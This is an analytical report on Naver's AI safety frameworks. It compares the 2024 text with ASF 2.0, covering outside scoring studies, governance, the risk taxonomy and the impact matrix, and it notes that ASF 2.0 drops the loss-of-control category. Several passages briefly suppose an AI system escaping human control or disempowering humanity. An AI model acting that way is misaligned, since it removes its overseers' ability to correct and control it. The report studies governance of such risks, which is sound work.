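For board oversight, the researchers relied on Naver's statement that the board or its risk management committee makes the final decisions. The criterion asks for a committee that oversees all decisions involving risk, but Naver's board decides only the issues that the working group refers to it. If the researchers had given 25% for each of the two criteria, Naver would have been about level with Cohere at the bottom.

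Naver scores higher than Google DeepMind on risk governance, 18% to 12%, mainly because Naver names the board as the final decision-maker, whereas Google DeepMind refers more vaguely to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". The higher score doesn't mean that Naver governs its AI more carefully.

The study also quotes the English version of Naver's framework. A scorer using the Korean version might have given less credit for calculating the probability of risks and more for restricting access to qualified users, but the total score would probably have changed very little.

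### How much the scores can show

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score only what a company writes in its framework, so a company with careful staff but a thin document will score poorly. This may apply to Naver, which earned no credit for its in-house red team because it described that work in a separate post. But the testing areas Naver has named would not fill the gaps on weapons or loss of control.

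The study can also overrate a company, because it checks whether a framework contains a process, not whether the process works well or whether anyone follows it. This favors Naver on evaluation frequency, where its stated schedule earned 90% without any evidence that the evaluations took place.

The researchers also set a deliberately high standard, which they call "aspirational". A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 54%. Several criteria, such as having an executive risk officer or an internal audit, go beyond the Commitments, so Naver's 10% does not measure how much of its promise it kept. Scoring also involves judgment, and the scale jumps from 10% to 25% to 50%, so the small gaps between Magic, Naver and Cohere mean little. The gap between Naver and the median is harder to dismiss, especially since METR found the same omissions with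 a simpler method.

Both rankings leave out the signatories that published no framework for severe risks. Naver came eleventh among the twelve companies that did publish one, but eight others had none to score. Both rankings also predate NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), so their results apply only to the 2024 text.

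## What has Naver done since, and what did the 2026 version change?

Since June 2024, Naver has spoken publicly about how it reviews AI services, but its main statements contain no results from the quarterly evaluations scheduled in the 2024 framework. ASF 2.0, published on 7 July 2026, moved the focus from models to services. It covers more everyday harms and gives safety staff more independence. It no longer covers loss of control, and it drops the evaluation schedule and the rule against releasing the riskiest systems.

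### Evidence of practice since 2024

A three-month cycle would have produced about eight evaluations between June 2024 and July 2026. Naver does not report any in ASF 2.0, on its AI safety page or in its accounts of a December 2024 presentation at the United Nations. It may have run them and kept the results private, since it did not promise in the 2024 framework to publish them.

The presentation took place in Geneva on 5 December 2024, by which time at least one quarterly evaluation was due. According to a press release from NAVER (2024), company lawyer Park Woo-chul mainly explained CHEC, the ethics consultation process that Naver had run since 2022. Park argued that ethics principles can become "mere platitudes" unless the people applying them understand how service teams work. Naver's longer account of the event describes CHEC as a discussion with planners and developers that runs from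 the first plans until after launch, rather than a one-sided inspection. Each account has one sentence about the AI Safety Framework.

According to the press release, in 2024 Naver also helped develop safety benchmarks at MLCommons, an open industry consortium, and became the first Korean company to join C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for tracing the origin of digital content. The C2PA work fits the Commitments' support for labeling AI-generated content, but it has little to do with severe risks.

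Naver published a safety score before it had a framework. Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs* reports that HyperCLOVA X scored highest for harmlessness among the models compared in its April 2024 technical report. Such a score measures how a model answers the test questions and is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could get from it.

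The best sign that Naver uses its new framework is the AI Safety Progress Report, which it published in September 2026. The report includes examples of Naver applying ASF 2.0 to real services, according to 정 (2026), in *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개*. The headline of 이데일리's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026) gives figures of 110 risks and 10,000 checks. That is much more detailed than the two risks in the 2024 framework, but the difficulty of the checks, and whether any concerned weapons, can't be judged from the count alone.

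Better outside evidence may become available. South Korea's AI Safety Institute had kept its model evaluations private since its launch in November 2024, but 이 (2026) reported in June, in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*, that it had decided to release them gradually. The evaluations cover major Korean and foreign models, so they may include Naver's. In October, 유 (2026) reported in *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로···네카오 대응은* that Naver and its Korean rival Kakao were combining their own assessments with outside verification. Naver says in ASF 2.0 that it consults independent experts on safety evaluations and major decisions, but it does not name them or promise to publish their advice.

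### Why Naver rewrote the framework

In ASF 2.0, NAVER (2026) gives three reasons for the change:

- Naver is building AI into its existing products, a strategy it calls "On-Service AI". The products include agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as shopping.
- AI services increasingly combine several models, some from outside the company. In 2024, most relied on one large language model.
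- South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general law on AI, came into effect on 22 January 2026.

The first two reasons are good grounds for checking services as well as models. A model that invents facts does far more harm in a service that answers questions about medicines than in a weather service. Combining models can also create new risks. For example, a shopping agent might use one model to read product pages and another to place orders, so a mistake by the first could cost the user money even if both models had passed their own tests.

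Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, presented ASF 2.0 at a forum in Seoul on 8 July. Song said the challenge had expanded "beyond simply making a single model safe", according to Lee (2026) in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*.

This makes the 2024 framework sound narrower than it was. The 2024 Korean text defines "AI systems" to include both models and services, and Naver used its misuse matrix to rate "AI service risk". On paper, at least, Naver was already responsible for checking services. None of Naver's three reasons explains why it should stop scheduling checks on models.

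### Nine kinds of risk

Naver's new AI Risk Taxonomy sorts risks by who could be harmed and what they could lose. It lists three groups to protect: users, members of society, and the "AI service ecosystem". Naver does not define the ecosystem, but it probably includes merchants and others whose business depends on Naver's services. For each group, the taxonomy lists three values to protect: life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination.

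This produces nine categories, but ASF 2.0 gives no examples. Some are easy to picture. For example, a shopping agent that orders the wrong product harms a user's economic value, and one that unfairly hides small merchants' goods harms the ecosystem's economic value. Others are harder to picture, such as a threat to the physical safety of an ecosystem.

Naver built the taxonomy on the misuse category from 2024. Helping someone make a chemical weapon would presumably belong under the life and physical safety of members of society, so the taxonomy can cover severe misuse without naming it. Loss of control fits less well. A system that escaped human control could endanger lives, but the warning signs would appear in the model's behavior, perhaps long before any service harmed anyone. The taxonomy lists people and values to protect and does not direct staff to look for those signs.

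### The AI Impact Assessment Matrix

Staff use the new matrix to decide how much care a service needs. They first ask whether the service belongs to a "special domain". If so, they rate its impact on the protected groups and values as high or low. If not, they look at how broadly people can use it.

| Type of service | Naver's rating | What Naver does |
|---|---|---|
| Special domain, high impact | High risk | Assesses the impact before launch and continues safety evaluations afterward |
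| Special domain, low impact | Notable risk | Sets up safety measures in advance, taking the domain's risks into account |
| General domain, broad scope | Notable risk | Sets up safety measures in advance, taking the variety of possible uses into account |
| General domain, narrow scope | Low risk | Sets up safety measures that fit the service, then responds to problems and makes improvements after launch |

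The matrix has only one cell for narrow services, rated "low risk", so it has no separate place for a narrow service that could do serious harm. But the accompanying text treats any general service with a high expected impact as a notable risk, and a careful team would follow the text.

The special domain is Naver's main link to the AI Basic Act. It covers areas that use "high-impact AI", which the Act defines as AI that could significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in certain fields, such as health care, hiring and lending. This improves on the 2024 framework, in which Naver decided what counted as a special purpose, because outsiders can look up the legal definition and Naver cannot change it.

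AI Tab, a search service Naver launched in June 2026, shows how the matrix might work. It answers all kinds of questions, so it probably belongs in the general domain with a broad scope. But Naver plans to extend it to real estate and health in the second half of 2026 (Lee, 2026, *If You Don't Know, Just Ask*). If the health features counted as high-impact AI, they would move into the special domain, and a high impact rating would require an assessment before launch.

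The new matrix works less well for catastrophic misuse. Under the 2024 matrix, Naver would probably withhold a general chatbot that explained how to make a nerve agent. Under ASF 2.0, the same chatbot is a notable risk, so Naver must set up safety measures in advance and evaluate the service. Naver says it uses evaluations to determine whether a service "meets our safety standards", but it does not publish the standards or say what happens to a service that fails. Staff would presumably delay the launch, but the new matrix does not require it.

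The AI Basic Act also imposes safety duties on models trained with very large amounts of compute. Naver does not mention these duties in ASF 2.0 or disclose how much compute its models used, so it is unclear whether the duties apply to Naver. If they do, Naver will need procedures for the model itself, but the new matrix covers only services.

### CHEC 2.0 and the AI Safety Center

Naver applies ASF 2.0 through CHEC 2.0, an expanded version of the consultation process that Park presented in Geneva. The original process dealt with ethics, and the new one adds safety and covers a service from planning until after launch. Service teams receive guidance and work through the risks with the AI Safety Center. Naver says it used CHEC 2.0 to review AI Tab at every stage from design to launch, so the process was in use before ASF 2.0 came out.

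Naver set up the AI Safety Center in March 2026 under its Chief Corporate Responsibility Officer. It is the middle part of a three-layer system:

1. **Execution:** Service teams apply ASF 2.0 as they plan services, run them and develop models.
2. **Management and support:** The AI Safety Center guides and trains those teams. The risk management working group from the 2024 structure is also in this layer.
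3. **Oversight:** The board, or its risk management committee, makes the final decisions.

The new center is probably the clearest improvement in ASF 2.0. Its only job is safety, whereas the Future AI Center also worked on advancing AI. Naver says the new center "maintains its independence".

The center's authority is less clear. Naver says the center manages, supports and trains, but does not say whether it can stop a launch if a service team disagrees. Naver also does not specify which disputes must go to the board, and neither did the 2024 framework.

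### The two versions compared

The table uses the English text of ASF 2.0. The Korean text may be more precise in places, as it was in 2024.

| Subject | 2024 framework | ASF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Loss of control and misuse | Nine categories of harm, developed from misuse |
| Loss of control | Defined, with its own assessment scale | No category |
| Timing of evaluations | Every three months, or after a sixfold increase in performance | Before and after launch, with no fixed interval or compute trigger |
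| Biochemical risks | Weapons in the English text, development of substances in the Korean | No mention |
| Strictest action | Do not deploy the system | Assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating |
| Access to sensitive systems | Authorized users only (in Korean, users with special qualifications) | No rule |
| Discrimination | Addressed through Korean datasets, with no risk category | One of three protected values |
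| Information for users | No procedure | Notices about generative AI where content might mislead people, and channels for reporting problems |
| First discussion of risks | Future AI Center | Service teams with the AI Safety Center |
| Cooperation | Safety institutes, the Frontier Model Forum, the UN and the OECD | South Korea's AI Safety Institute, a Korean telecommunications standards body and the UN Global Compact |

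The Korean text of 2024 also contains the procedures that ASF 2.0 drops, so none of them was a quirk of the English translation.

ASF 2.0 is stronger on harms that Naver's users are likely to encounter. The 2024 framework had no procedure for false statements or biased data. Naver's safety evaluations now cover "harmful or inaccurate outputs", and discrimination is a risk category.

ASF 2.0 still covers models to some extent. Teams that develop them must follow the AI Safety Center's guidance, and the center examines safety "from the model to the service". But ASF 2.0 has no procedure for testing a model on its own. It also sets no threshold for an intolerable risk, so the largest gap in the 2024 framework remains.

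### Whether the 2024 framework is still in force

Naver has not clearly stated whether ASF 2.0 replaces the 2024 framework. The older framework's English PDF is still on Naver's website. Its cover names the AI Safety Center, so someone must have edited it in or after March 2026, which would be odd if Naver had abandoned the document. However, the text still assigns the first discussion of risks to the Future AI Center.

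The evidence that ASF 2.0 replaced the 2024 version is stronger. Naver now calls the earlier version "ASF Beta", which suggests a trial, and describes the new governance structure as an advance on the old one. Naver's AI safety page presents and links only to ASF 2.0. Lee describes ASF 2.0 as an "updated version" rather than an addition.

If this reading is right, Naver has dropped the quarterly evaluations and the "do not deploy" rule without announcing it. ASF 2.0 explains why Naver added services but not why it removed these parts. If Naver instead treats both documents as active, its staff have two matrices that can require different actions for the same system, and they have no rule for choosing between them.

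### Are Naver's models frontier models?

The case for dropping the model evaluations depends on whether Naver builds frontier AI. In August 2024, Naver called HyperCLOVA X "a frontier AI model". ASF 2.0 uses the word "frontier" only once, to describe what the 2024 framework was for. In July 2026, Lee reported that Naver was focusing on its own services rather than competing with global technology companies on the performance of general-purpose language models. This suggests that Naver's models probably do not match the most advanced ones, which they would have to do to meet the Commitments' definition of frontier AI, but it is not a direct comparison.

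A service-based framework would then make good sense. Naver's services reach tens of millions of people, who are much more likely to encounter bad advice, fraud or discrimination than an AI system that disempowers humanity. Testing a weaker model for loss of control every three months may also take staff time that could go into finding those harms. And if Naver builds a service on another company's model, it can control only how the service uses the model, not how the other company trains it.

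The objection is that ordinary service reviews are a poor way to find the severe risks from frontier models that the Commitments concern. Someone reviewing a shopping assistant has little reason to test whether the underlying model can help design a toxin. Naver also rents its models through its cloud platform to businesses that build their own services, and ASF 2.0 does not explain who reviews those services. Being behind the frontier offers only limited reassurance, because today's second-rank models may have abilities that worried governments when the leading models first acquired them. Naver could also buy access to another developer's frontier model and deploy it.

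Outside reactions have so far added little to this debate. Lee's report on the launch and 박 (2026), in *이용자 보호로 개념 확장…네이버, 'AI 안전성 체계 2.0' 공개*, quote only Song. Both also say Naver unveiled the 2024 framework at the AI Seoul Summit, although it came out four weeks later. ASF 2.0 itself mentions neither the summit nor the Commitments. 유 presents the wider scope as a move in the same direction as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A September article by 김 (2026), *AI 안전도 '그들만의 리그'…기술 가진 자가 규칙 만든다*, describes a safety debate that is narrowing to the countries and companies with frontier models, which increasingly shape the standards. The article is not about ASF 2.0, but on its account Naver may have less influence over those standards if it no longer presents itself as a frontier developer.

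Naver is still building models, however. It has committed 4,000 of its own GPUs, the chips used to train AI, to a project on AI specialized in security, according to *2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현* (장, 2026). The chips are worth about 200 billion won, and the stated aim is a Korean model that the country could use in a national crisis without relying on foreign ones. The project probably concerns cybersecurity, and a model that finds software flaws for defenders to fix could also help attackers.

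Such a model might fall outside the Commitments, which cover only general-purpose AI. Under the 2024 framework, it would probably have been a special-purpose system, available to authorized users at most. Under ASF 2.0, its treatment depends on whether its use counts as high-impact AI under the Act. Even the strictest cell does not limit who may have access to it.
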